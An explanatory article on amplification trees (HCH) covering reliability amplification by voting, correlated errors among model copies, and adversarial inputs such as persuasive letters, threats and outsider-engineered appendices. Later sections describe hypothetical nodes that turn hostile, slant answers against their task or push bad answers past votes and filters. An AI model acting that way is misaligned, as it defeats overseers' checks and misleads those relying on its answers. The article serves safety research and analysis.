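# Adversarial inputs and self-spreading ideas in amplification trees

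## What an amplification tree is, and why it was proposed for moral questions

An amplification tree is a procedure for answering a hard question by dividing it among many copies of one reasoner. A person receives the question, gives parts of it to copies of themselves, and uses their replies to write an answer. Each copy can divide its own part in the same way, so the questions form a tree and the answers are passed back up it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an ideal version in January 2016 and named it HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". He wanted a precise way to state what a person would conclude, about values and actions as well as facts, after far more thought than one lifetime allows.

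The exemplar is the person whose behaviour every copy reproduces, and each copy in the tree is a node. A node has little time, perhaps a day, but a tree can have many nodes. If every node passes ten subquestions to the level below and the tree is ten levels deep, it has 1,111,111,111 nodes, which together do about three million years of thinking.

In symbols, let H(q, O) be the answer the exemplar gives to question q when they can consult an oracle O. HCH is an oracle that satisfies

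HCH(q) = H(q, HCH)

for every q. The definition is circular, and the exemplar's habits decide whether it yields anything useful. An exemplar who passes every question on unchanged creates an endless tower of copies, none of whom does any work. One who asks only for things simpler than the question in hand eventually reaches questions that a copy can answer unaided. Practical versions also need a hard limit. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a survey by a non-profit research organisation, each node has a budget of calls and decides how much of it a subquestion may spend. HCH is the limiting case in which the budget has no bound.

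### One moral question, two levels down

Suppose a charity can spend a grant on bed nets or flood defences. The bed nets would save about 2,000 people from malaria in the next few years. The flood defences would have an even chance of saving 5,000 people a century from now. (The figures are invented.) The exemplar, whom Christiano calls Hugh, is asked which to fund.

The expected numbers of lives, 2,000 and 2,500, are easy to calculate. Hugh is less sure that he can compare them directly, so he sends down two subquestions. Does a life count for less because the person will live later? Does a charity owe more to people alive now than to people who do not yet exist?

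The copy of Hugh who gets the question about later lives knows nothing of nets or floods. He asks another copy what reasons people give for discounting future welfare, and that copy gives three: the benefit may never arrive, later generations will probably be richer, and people care more about what is near. He sends this list to a different copy and asks which reasons would still apply if the benefit were certain. That copy replies that the first would not, that future wealth matters more for gifts of money than for saving lives, and that the preference for what is near is a feeling he would not defend on reflection. The copy who asked them both then reports that one should allow for uncertainty once and not discount for the date itself.

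The copy who gets the question about present people also consults two others. One tells him that promises and shared membership in a community can give some people a stronger claim to help. The other considers a more familiar choice between rescuing some neighbours and rescuing a larger number of strangers, and judges that the neighbours' claim is perhaps a fifth stronger. The first copy then returns a factor of about 1.2.

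At the top, Hugh multiplies 2,000 by 1.2 and gets 2,400, which is less than 2,500. He recommends the flood defences by a narrow margin and adds that the verdict depends on how much extra weight present people deserve. Seven copies of Hugh have taken part, including the one at the top.

If the factor had been 1.3, the nets would have won. The factor used came from one copy thinking about neighbours and strangers, and nothing outside the tree can show whether it is right. Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* illustrates the method with an easier case, chess. To learn whether White wins from a position, a node asks about every position White can reach in one move, and its copies do the same for Black. The questions end at checkmates, which anyone can recognise, so a careful exemplar's answer at the top can be perfect, whereas the questions in the charity tree end at more of Hugh's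 judgment.

### Weak and strong HCH

In the charity example, each copy vanished after answering, an arrangement called weak HCH. If the top node wants to know where the 1.2 came from, he has to ask a new copy, who remembers nothing of the earlier reasoning.

In strong HCH the copies remain available. Ought describes this with numbered references. When a node creates a copy, it receives a reference to it, say @1. When the node sends @1 a message, it gets a reply and a new reference, @2, to the copy as he is after the exchange. @1 still refers to the copy as he was before the exchange, so the node can go back and try a different question. It can also put a reference in a message, just as it can include a pointer to a document it has not read. Hugh could therefore go back to the copy who favoured the neighbours and press him on whether a charity's beneficiaries resemble neighbours at all, or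 send a third copy to question both him and someone who defends a factor of exactly 1.

Real people cannot return to an earlier state of mind on request, so Ought gives the follow-up message to a different worker, who reads the first worker's notes. Christiano originally described the weak form, but in his later writing "HCH" usually means the strong one. The strong form can do more because a node can cross-examine a copy at length, but a long conversation also gives the copy more chances to persuade the questioner, whether or not the copy is right.

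### From the tree to a trained model

Nobody can employ a billion copies of Hugh, so Christiano proposed approximating the tree with machine learning by alternating two steps. Amplification combines many copies of a weaker agent into a slower, stronger system. Distillation trains a fast model to reproduce that system's behavior.

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme, starts with a model, A₀, that imitates the human working alone. The human then works with several copies of A₀, and trainers teach a new model, A₁, to give the team's answers directly, which is faster. Next the human works with copies of A₁, and trainers use that team's answers to train A₂. If the human consults two assistants each time, A₁ stands in for three people, A₂ for seven (the size of the charity tree) and A₁₀ for 2,047.

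Cotra compares this with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. A slow search through possible moves improved on a neural network's first guesses, and the network then learned to predict the result of the search. The result of each game also corrects the program, but in Christiano's scheme a person directs the amplification and there is no outside score. Cotra therefore lists some demanding conditions. Both steps must keep the system loyal to what the human wants, and at least some people must be capable enough that, with unlimited delegation, memory and time, they could solve any problem that a more intelligent system could.

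*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the training loop on five algorithmic puzzles. One asked where item x ends up after a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 items is repeated k times. To find its place after ten reshuffles, the system asks where x goes after five, and then where the item now in that place goes after five more. The other puzzles were evaluating chains of definitions, summing table entries that match a pattern, finding the label of a connected group and measuring distances in a network. A hand-written algorithm split the questions and recombined the answers in place of a person. A second model learned to imitate that algorithm, and the main model trained on the answers the two models produced together.

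It worked on all five. The main model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm per puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is decent evidence that the loop can be stable when someone already knows how to divide the problem. Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the company's announcement of the work, confirms that no human had yet supplied the training signal.

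Christiano and colleagues discuss values only in an appendix, in an untested sketch that breaks down a comparison of two public transit designs. Under the trade-off between immediate and distant costs, they list interest rates, the returns on other uses of the money, and "our intrinsic time preferences". The last is very nearly the charity's problem. They hoped that a model would learn such value judgments while it learned to plan. For the puzzles, they could count mistakes by checking against the right answers, but they could not have done so here because, as they write, what makes an answer good is implicit in the way the human combines the subanswers.

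Distillation also discards the tree. The trained model may reach its answers in a very different way from the human, and it keeps no record of who asked what. If the copy who supplied the 1.2 was wrong, his mistake remains as a tendency in A₂, and A₃ learns from a team that relies on A₂.

### Christiano's reason for the proposal, and his doubts

*Implementing our considered judgment* gives the fuller case for defining good judgment this way. Suppose you spend a few days on a question with all the usual tools, plus an oracle that instantly returns your own considered judgment on any related question. Call the oracle J, and let R[J] be the set of answers you would reach with its help. If R[J] = J, further reflection of this kind leaves your views unchanged, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The equation R[J] = J defines HCH. Questions and answers are computer files of limited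 size, and the oracle may randomize its answers, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one solution.

The equation refers only to what a particular person would do in a few days with particular tools, and contains no theory of what is good. Anyone who has J can carry out a step of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" aims at something similar, what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, but it does not come with a procedure. This is why Christiano described HCH as "our best precisely specified model" of a human's enlightened judgment. He expected that a node could do more than divide questions. It could also ask how best to approach a question, look for considerations it had missed, and check its own argument for flaws.

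He also called it "a pretty problematic model" and defended it partly by arguing that it had few rivals. One of his worries is about the exemplar's ability. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, he writes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, because the child would not know what to ask. Adults know to ask how they should approach a question and have time to use the reply, so Christiano thinks there is a good chance that they have crossed a threshold that the child has not. This is fairly convincing in mathematics. In ethics it is harder to say what having crossed the threshold would look like, and a person who had not crossed it would not have failed proofs to alert them, as they might in mathematics.

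The equation can also have bad solutions. Christiano imagines an answer V that makes anyone who reads it reply V to whatever question they are working on. An oracle that always returned V would satisfy R[J] = J. He thinks such an extreme case is unlikely, if only because a person can answer some questions without consulting anyone, but he allows that milder harmful effects could spread between related questions without copying themselves exactly. He hopes that copies can scrutinise their reasoning in enormous detail. He likens this to computing with faulty parts, where checking helps only if the checks remove errors faster than they add them.

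### Corrigible nodes and three ways to lose them

This kind of scrutiny needs nodes that help others find their mistakes. Christiano calls such nodes corrigible, a term he uses broadly for an agent that keeps the person it serves informed, helps them make better decisions and clarify their preferences, leaves them in control, and helps them find out whether it is the right agent. A corrigible copy of Hugh would return his 1.2 with an explanation of how he got it and how unsure he was. Christiano's June 2017 essay *Corrigibility* argues that such agents tolerate small errors well. An agent with a slightly wrong idea of its user's values still knows that the user would prefer a better one, so it helps correct the error. He compares a series of such agents to walkers at the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble does no lasting harm. Much of his optimism about amplification depends on this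 picture. He grants, though, that learned corrigibility can itself break down, so it cannot be the protection against breakdowns.

A node in the charity tree could fail its questioner in any of these ways:

- A random lapse: the copy comparing neighbours with strangers misplaces a decimal point and returns 12 instead of 1.2.
- An attack, an input that reliably makes a node stop cooperating or answer badly: the case file includes a donor's letter so cunningly written that any Hugh who reads it recommends the donor's favourite project.
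- An attractor, a small set of messages such that a node given one of them tends to produce another: a copy replies that a coming catastrophe matters more than anything else, the node above finds this gripping and passes on its own version, and the top node ends up writing about the catastrophe.

The catastrophe message is also a meme, meaning an idea, argument or style that passes from one mind or model to another. It can arise even if nobody intends to harm the charity.

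The easiest check is to put the same question to fresh copies. This exposes the lapse, since four new Hughs will probably say something near 1.2, and a vote can then discard the 12. But it doesn't help against the letter, because every fresh copy reads the same words and fails in the same way, and their agreement looks like confidence.

When an idea is an attractor, the result of a rerun depends on where it starts. Fresh copies who receive the catastrophe message will mostly pass on something like it. Rerunning the whole branch from its original question may expose the idea, provided it entered through one copy's unusual reasoning. Even that is doubtful in a large tree. If one node in a million comes up with the idea unprompted, about 1,100 nodes in a tree of 1.1 billion will do so, and the second run will have its own such nodes.

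## Random errors and reliability amplification

Even a careful person occasionally makes a random error, and a larger tree has more chances for one. Suppose an answer depends on ten decisions, each made by a different copy of Hugh with an independent 1% chance of error. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If trainers distil that team into a new model and ten copies of the new model work together, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%. After a third round it is 99.996%. The tree of 1.1 billion nodes would need an error rate below about six in ten billion per node to have even odds of containing no errors.

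This arithmetic assumes that one bad decision spoils the result, which is true of some tasks. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a language model computes MD5, a standard procedure for reducing a file to a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. Each call depends on the ones before, so an error in any of them makes the fingerprint wrong. At 99% accuracy per call, the model would succeed about 14% of the time, and at 95%, about four times in 100,000. A fairly small model completed all 196 calls and returned the right fingerprint, which suggests that its accuracy per call was well above 99%.

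Errors in the charity question are easier to catch. If a copy returns 12 instead of 1.2, the node above may notice that no sensible person gives neighbours twelve times the weight of strangers. Christiano was concerned with a worse failure, in which a node stops being corrigible. Others can check the working of a node that makes an honest mistake, but a hostile node may try to get its bad answer accepted. He therefore assumed that one such node corrupts everything built on its answer. In his model, an agent follows a well-meaning policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε (epsilon, the error rate). The choice is random and does not depend on the question.

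### A vote among three copies

In October 2016 Christiano proposed a repair, reliability amplification, which combines copies that fail rarely and at random into a group that fails more rarely. For a single decision, it works as follows:

1. Draw three copies, A, B and C, of the same agent.
2. Let them talk for a while.
3. Have each of them propose an action.
4. Hold an approval vote, in which each copy may approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
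5. Choose at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If each copy is hostile with probability ε = 1%, all three copies are corrigible 97.03% of the time, and any of their proposals is acceptable. Two or three are hostile with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or 0.0298%, and the group fails. In the remaining 2.94% of cases exactly one is hostile, and the outcome depends on whether the other two can recognise each other, or at least recognise a good proposal.

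If the other two copies can always overrule a lone hostile one, the group fails only 0.03% of the time, over thirty times less often than a single copy. If the copies can't tell good proposals from bad ones and the group ends up choosing at random, it fails exactly 1% of the time, as often as a single copy. If a lone hostile copy gets its way one time in ten, the group fails about 0.32% of the time. A vote among three such groups would lower the rate to about 0.1%, but it takes nine copies and much more discussion.

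These differences determine whether the tree becomes more or less reliable as it grows. With the ideal vote, ten decisions with a 0.03% error rate each give a combined rate of 0.3%, and another round of voting and teamwork lowers that to 0.03%. The rate keeps falling if it starts below about 3.5%, but an agent that starts at 5% reaches 7% after one round. When a hostile copy wins one time in ten, a single vote per decision raises the error rate of the team of ten from 1% to 3.2%, and two layers of voting barely keep it at 1%.

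### What the copies must be able to do

Engineers have long made computers fault-tolerant by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. This works because there is one right result and every working machine produces it. Copies of Hugh answering the charity's question, however, may disagree even when all of them are working properly.

Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random among 100 answers, 99 good and one bad. Three copies will usually give three different answers. If the copies with good answers have no way of agreeing with each other, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and no procedure can bring the error rate below 1%. In the charity tree, three corrigible copies might return factors of 1.15, 1.2 and 1.3, each with a decent argument, and no exact value would have a majority. The copies therefore talk first, and each may approve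 more than one proposal.

Approval voting can go wrong when the voters are too agreeable. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three agents discuss questions from six benchmarks, and changed only the decision rule. The agents all ran on the same Llama 3 model but had different expert roles. Approval voting left 59% of discussions without a decision, and the agents often approved every answer. In Christiano's scheme, the random draw would then choose the answer, and the error rate would return to ε. On a broad knowledge test, the agents scored 53.3% with a single vote each and 43.0% with approval voting. Longer discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy on the one benchmark where it was tested. Having each agent draft an answer before any contact raised performance by up to 3.3%.

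These results come from an 8-billion-parameter model that is weak by today's standards, and discussion seems to suit stronger models better. In the legal reasoning tests of *L-MAD* (2026), models with 30 billion parameters or more generally did better when they had to negotiate a single conclusion, while models with 8 billion did better when they reasoned separately and voted at the end. In negotiation, the smaller models tended to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning even if it was badly flawed. All the agents in both sets of tests were trying to help. An agreeable agent would presumably do worse in Christiano's hard case, where one participant argues in bad faith.

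The vote also requires copies of roughly equal ability, which copies of one exemplar should have. If each draw gives a malicious superintelligence with probability ε and a friendly human otherwise, two humans will probably lose an argument to one superintelligence. Even if the humans never adopt its proposal, it can sway their choice between their own proposals towards the one more likely to end badly. Copies as clever as the malicious one can offset this by favouring the better option, but not when the failures are too subtle for them to foresee.

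Voting can also fail over a series of decisions. Suppose the grant runs for five years, with a choice to make each year. Three corrigible copies arrive with three different plans, all good, and the vote selects A's first move. In the second year, only A knows what that move was for. If A then fails, B and C can't carry on, so the vote no longer protects the group from one copy's failure. Christiano answers that the copies must be able to build a joint plan that any of them could continue. He would accept pairs of copies that can do this, provided the third could judge between them if one failed later. The problem is greatest in strong HCH, where the copies persist.

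### The balance between reliability and capability

All this talking takes time. A copy that spends part of its day criticising other proposals has less of the day for the question, so each vote makes the group somewhat less capable than it could have been. Christiano's condition for progress weighs that loss against the gain from amplification:

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

Δ′ is the capability that one round of capability amplification adds, and R′ is the factor by which that round multiplies the error rate. Δ is the capability that one round of reliability amplification removes, and R is the factor by which it divides the error rate. Undoing an increase of R′ takes log R′ / log R rounds of voting, which remove Δ × log R′ / log R in capability. The system gains capability overall only if Δ′ is larger than that, which is the condition rearranged. For a team of ten decisions, R′ is about 10.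 If a hostile copy wins one time in ten, R is about 3, so each round of capability amplification needs about two rounds of voting and has to add more capability than they remove.

With the ideal vote, R grows as the error rate falls, from about 34 at an error rate of 1% to about 330 at 0.1%, so the condition holds for any agent that starts out reliable enough. Christiano thought the condition plausible in general but far from certain. He also noted that the exemplar and the training process limit how low the error rate can go. A group may fail only once in 3,000 decisions, but a model that learns imperfectly to imitate it will fail more often.

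The repair matters most when distillation works by imitation, because an imitator copies the overseer's rare bad decisions along with the good ones. If the model instead learns from rewards, an overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the average reward for an action by only about 0.01, which is too little to make a very bad action look attractive. Christiano included the approval vote in his prototype code in 2016 but reported no experiment with it.

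### A million steps without an error

Nine years later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo, et al., 2025) applied decomposition and voting together to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The success rate of leading models working alone had collapsed beyond five or six disks.

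Each move went to a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the rules, the standard strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the position after it. The system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other answer.

Meyerson and colleagues worked out how large the lead has to be. Let p be the chance that a single sample is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong samples agree with each other. The right answer then gains a lead of k votes first with probability

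1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and a task of s steps succeeds with that probability raised to the power s. For a million steps at p = 99%, a lead of three gives about a 34% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of four gives 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task costs only slightly more per step. The formula also has a threshold at p = ½. If p is 40%, waiting for a lead of three cuts the right answer's chance to 23%.

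The system also threw away any response that was longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words) or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. In the tests behind this rule, responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Such long responses were too rare to change the average error rate much, but the filter mattered because confused responses tended to cluster on the same steps. Without it, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than independent errors would produce.

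The full run had no errors, and voting settled most steps in the first few rounds, but step 10,241 took 18 rounds. Some samples on that step mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one and moved disk 13 onto disk 14, and new calls given the same position made the same mistake. The correct move eventually won the vote. If each sample had been slightly less than 50% likely to choose the correct move on that step, the million-step run would probably have failed.

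The puzzle suits voting because each step is small and checkable, which gives the system almost everything that Christiano had to hope for. There is one correct next move, so correct samples match exactly and the copies don't need to negotiate. The position and the previous move contain everything the next call needs, so no call holds a private plan that could be lost. The rules determine the right answer, so the team could measure p on 10,000 random steps before the real run and check that two separate runs never failed on the same step. A short program could also reject a position with a missing or duplicated disk without knowing the right move.

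The team also supplied the strategy, whereas a node in an amplification tree has to decide how to divide a question. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had agents vote on how to split each problem as well as on the answers. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is closer to what Hugh's copies do, though the agents were still working on problems with definite right answers.

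### When the copies fail together

The same method can fail on a much shorter puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried it on Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two blocks of pieces along a line by sliding and jumping them. They gave each move to a separate call to OpenAI's o4-mini, with the optimal strategy in the prompt, and again waited for a lead of three votes. The system succeeded 76% of the time with 11 pieces in each block (143 moves) and 16% of the time with 12 (168 moves).

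In the Towers of Hanoi, the same model's error rate was at most 8% on every step with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping it made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and on those steps extra votes make a wrong answer more likely. Pushkin and Abbé improved on this by having the model play eight moves ahead, from both the current position and the previous one, whenever the first samples disagreed. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction soon afterwards, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. This raised the success rate to 56% with 12 pieces and 76% with 13. The method depends on the puzzle exposing mistakes quickly, and it would still miss an error that all the first samples shared.

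Shared failures do damage even when they are rare. Suppose again that each copy fails 1% of the time, but that all copies share 30% of those failures. Then all copies fail together on 0.3% of questions and vote unanimously for a bad answer. The other failures are independent and add only about 0.015% to the failure rate of a group of three. The group therefore fails about 0.31% of the time, ten times as often as it would if all failures were independent, and a hundred copies would still fail 0.3% of the time. Over ten decisions by groups of three, the chance of at least one failure is about 3.1%.

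More rounds of voting will barely reduce that figure, because nearly all the failures left after the first vote are shared. For a second vote, R is therefore close to 1, log R is close to 0, and Δ / log R is very large. Christiano's condition then fails no matter how much capability amplification adds. He would say that questions that defeat every copy are a separate problem, security amplification, and his model of a random lapse does exclude them. But someone who sees only the error rate can't tell how much of it comes from each kind of failure.

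*Odds Law* (2026) gives the exact limit in a theorem. Let S be whatever the voters share on a given occasion, such as the question, their training or a blind spot, and let p(S) be the chance that a voter is right given S. As the committee grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the probability that p(S) is below ½, which is 0.3% in the example. If S makes every voter worse but never pushes p(S) below ½, a large enough committee still reaches the right answer, though correlation slows this convergence. When any two votes have a correlation of γ, the committee's vote share varies at least as much as that of 1/γ independent voters. At γ = 0.3, that is a little over three voters, however large the committee.

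### How often models make the same mistake

The nearest thing to data on copies of a single node comes from *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), in which eight models answered 1,171 benchmark problems eight times each. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The most informative comparison is between reasoning mode on and off in two sizes of Qwen3, since each model's weights stay the same. On a set of mathematics problems with no fixed list of options, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. On graduate-level science questions with three wrong options each, where chance would give 33%, the figures were 77% and 65%. Reasoning raised the rate in all ten comparisons.

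So copies that think longer are more likely to go wrong in the same way, though they go wrong less often. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell by a factor of 2.7. On the main mathematics set, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement whether reasoning was on or off. Althoubi also tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

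Majority voting can make a right answer less likely on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions and compared the majority answer with a single sample. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because voting helped a lot on a minority of questions. The questions were too hard for both models, and stronger models would do better on them. But any model would show the same pattern at the edge of its ability, where agreement among samples is weak evidence that an answer is right. On the questions where samples agreed most, the most popular answer was right 52.5% of the time for one model and 28.6% for the other.

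A frontier model had a similar problem with video clips whose meaning the viewer has to infer. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote of three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4, while one ordinary call scored 78.5. The runs shared misreadings, such as counting the same thing twice because it appeared in two shots.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of over 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On a larger one, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when company and architecture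 differed, so using better nodes may not make voting safer.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote presumably fell short partly because weak models had the same vote as strong ones, as in Christiano's point about balanced abilities.

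A group can choose how many approvals to require. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 models on screening tasks, where wrongly accepting a case can be more or less serious than wrongly rejecting one. Their best thresholds reduced the total loss by 15.7% compared with a simple majority, and most of that reduction came from accounting for this difference. This suggests that a tree should require unanimity before making a recommendation that would be hard to reverse. Shared errors still limit how low the majority's error rate can go.

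In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) shows that no vote or other method of choosing among the voters' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time, where β is the share of questions on which every voter is wrong. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models that Chen tested were wrong, so β was 5.2%, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The value of β predicted from the correlation between pairs of models was only about 2.1%.

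Pairs can mislead in this way because they don't determine what happens to the whole group. Imagine three models that each miss ten questions out of 100, with every pair missing four in common. If the four are the same for every pair, β is 4%. If each pair has its own four, no question defeats all three and β is zero. (A majority vote does worse in the second case, failing on twelve questions, but a rule that could spot the lone right answer would never fail.)

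Chen found that the gains from combining models come from voters that fail on different questions. A tree whose nodes all copy Hugh has little of that variety. Its β is at least the share of questions that Hugh reliably gets wrong. A few hundred marked answers are enough to estimate β for mathematics, but nobody has a marking scheme for the charity's question.

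## Inputs that turn a node against its task

Some questions defeat every copy of Hugh because they are too hard for him. But an attack, such as the donor's letter, reliably makes a node that was trying to help work against its task. An attack can arrive as a question, a document or another copy's reply. It need not contain a lie or be meant to cause harm. Hugh might read a sincere argument, conclude that the charity does more harm than good, and begin slanting his answers to stop its work.

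### Why all the copies fail together

In Christiano's model of random lapses, a copy has the same small chance of failing on every question. Under attack, the chance depends on the input. Let p(x) be the probability that a copy fails on input x, and compare two exemplars who both fail about 1% of the time on average. The careless one has p(x) = 1% for every input. The gullible one fails 99% of the time on one input in a hundred and almost never on the rest. If ten copies of the careless exemplar receive the same input, all ten fail with probability 10⁻²⁰. If ten copies of the gullible one receive one of his bad inputs, all ten fail 90% of the time, and a majority almost always fails.

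*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures p(x), which it calls the elicitation probability, in language models. Many queries had a small chance of drawing out a harmful answer even when the model refused nearly every time. Real models therefore fall between the careless exemplar and the gullible one. Asking the same question many times can distinguish a lapse from an attack, but only if someone can recognise a bad answer.

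Ten copies of Hugh fail together because they have the same memories, habits and blind spots. A model trained to imitate Hugh inherits the weakness, because if Hugh would give in to the letter, a model that resisted would be a less accurate copy. The trainers may never have shown it such a letter, and then nobody knows how it will respond until it receives one.

The model can also acquire weaknesses that Hugh lacks. In 2022 David Udell, then a philosophy PhD student, gave the example of a program that learns to find bone tumours in one hospital's X-rays. If the program relies on the tint of those images, it will make mistakes on images from another hospital's machine, and someone who knows about the tint can steer its diagnoses. Christiano accepts that amplification can't remove weaknesses that come from training rather than from Hugh.

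### Udell's three kinds of harmful question

Udell discusses what he calls adversarial questions, which lead a researcher to rethink his goals so thoroughly that he stops answering in good faith. He describes three kinds: ideological arguments, credible threats and the products of unconstrained search.

Political manifestos have persuaded some readers to abandon their previous goals, recruit others and fight rival ideas. Udell thinks designers can manage this risk by choosing an exemplar who isn't easily converted, recording him only in a sober working frame of mind, and warning him about arguments that might change his values. He also doubts that a message of 280 characters, the length of a tweet, could persuade someone the way a book can. One reader objected that a short message need only make the node above curious enough to ask a follow-up question, because the reply can continue the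 argument.

Credible threats worry Udell more. He imagines a node that uses an automated theorem prover to check its formal models of the world. The prover returns a valid proof that, unless the node acts in a certain way, someone will simulate many copies of the node up to this moment and then torture them. If the node can find no error, it will probably obey. Nobody has yet found a convincing argument of this sort, which suggests to Udell that they are uncommon among the arguments people have explored, but he adds that only one needs to exist.

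This is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof has to assume that somebody exists who would carry out the threat, and a theorem prover can't establish that. Hugh could also decide in advance to ignore all such threats, which would remove most of the reason for making them. The more likely danger is that he would believe a flawed proof.

Unconstrained search covers everything else that a powerful program might turn up among all possible texts. That includes strings that express no idea at all but affect a reader much as flashing lights affect someone with epilepsy. Udell's argument that harmful texts of some kind exist runs roughly as follows:

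1. The design of the tree fixes which inputs a node can receive, and even a limit of 280 characters allows an enormous number.
2. People have met only a tiny part of that set.
3. Natural selection did not make the human brain provably secure against text.
4. It would therefore be remarkable if people had already met the most powerful inputs, and some short text probably exists that would turn a careful person.

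The first two premises are safe. Written English carries very roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2²⁸⁰, or 10⁸⁴, plausible 280-character messages. Eight billion people, each reading one every ten seconds, day and night for 80 years, would read about 2 × 10¹⁸.

The third premise is true but supports less than it seems to. The lack of a security proof doesn't show that an exploitable weakness exists. The size of the set is also weak evidence, because nearly all the strings in it are nonsense and do nothing to a reader, as Udell himself says. History gives better support, since some texts have plainly changed people's goals. But those texts were mostly long, and they converted only some of their readers. An attack on a tree has to work in less than a day on one particular person who has been warned.

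So any given exemplar would plausibly be turned against its task by some input, but it is much less certain that a short input would do it. Even if such inputs exist, a tree's safety depends on how often its nodes meet them, which depends partly on whether anyone is looking for them.

### Where an attack can come from

The simplest source of adversarial input is the original question. The donor's letter arrives in the case file, so the people running the tree can at least inspect it before any node does.

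A node can also find an attack during its own work. If Hugh asks a computer to search all possible arguments for the one he would find most convincing, it may return something that convinces him for bad reasons. He intends no harm, but his search in effect looks for his own weak points. The theorem prover in Udell's threat example finds an attack by accident.

A node that has turned is more dangerous, because it can choose what to send. Udell compares reading library books at random with reading books that someone picked to convert you. The turned node knows its audience perfectly, since the node above is another Hugh. In weak HCH, a turned node can reach the rest of the tree only through its one answer, because any copies it creates report only to it. In strong HCH, nodes pass references to one another, so a turned node may talk to many others.

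Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has questioned many of Christiano's proposals, raised a possibility that Udell had left out. An outsider, perhaps with a powerful AI, could search for a message that looks innocuous but leads the tree to produce the attack itself. Suppose the donor sends a technical appendix on flood risk instead of a persuasive letter. The node that reads it asks a copy to check the appendix's model. That copy asks another to look for cases where the model breaks down, and the donor has designed the model so that this search produces a text that turns any node that reads it against its task. The node at the top has seen only the appendix. A filter on incoming documents would miss the attack, because the harmful text doesn't exist until the tree writes it.

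Dai's objection undercuts Udell's main reason for confidence. Udell had argued that a tree could avoid most attacks by sticking to ordinary human reasoning, which has produced few harmful texts, and avoiding alien kinds of search. But an outsider can do the alien search elsewhere and send the tree the result. Udell replied that he had assumed no AI-assisted adversary could reach the tree, and had expected it to withstand only the inputs it might meet in its own research.

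That is a reasonable assumption for a sealed research project, but not for a tree like the charity's, which reads documents from interested parties. Christiano has aimed for a more demanding standard, in which the system withstands any adversary no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce. Dai doubted that limiting the adversary in this way makes the task easier. Defenders can try to prove a system secure, but then they need a formal definition of "no smarter". They can also look for weaknesses and fix them, but an attacker with different abilities may find ones they missed.

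### How many attacks a large tree would meet

Suppose that one query in 10⁸ would turn Hugh against his task. If he answered one query a minute for 40 hours a week, he would receive such a query about once every 800 years, on average. The 10⁹ queries handled by a large tree would include about ten.

Jones and colleagues give the general formula. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure among n queries is

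1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If one query in 10⁸ always succeeds as an attack and the others never do, the chance that a tree contains at least one successful attack is about 10% for 10⁷ queries, 63% for 10⁸ and 99.995% for 10⁹. Christiano thinks testers could check about 10⁸ short queries. If they found no attack, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10⁸ (at 95% confidence), or about thirty attacks in a tree of 10⁹ queries.

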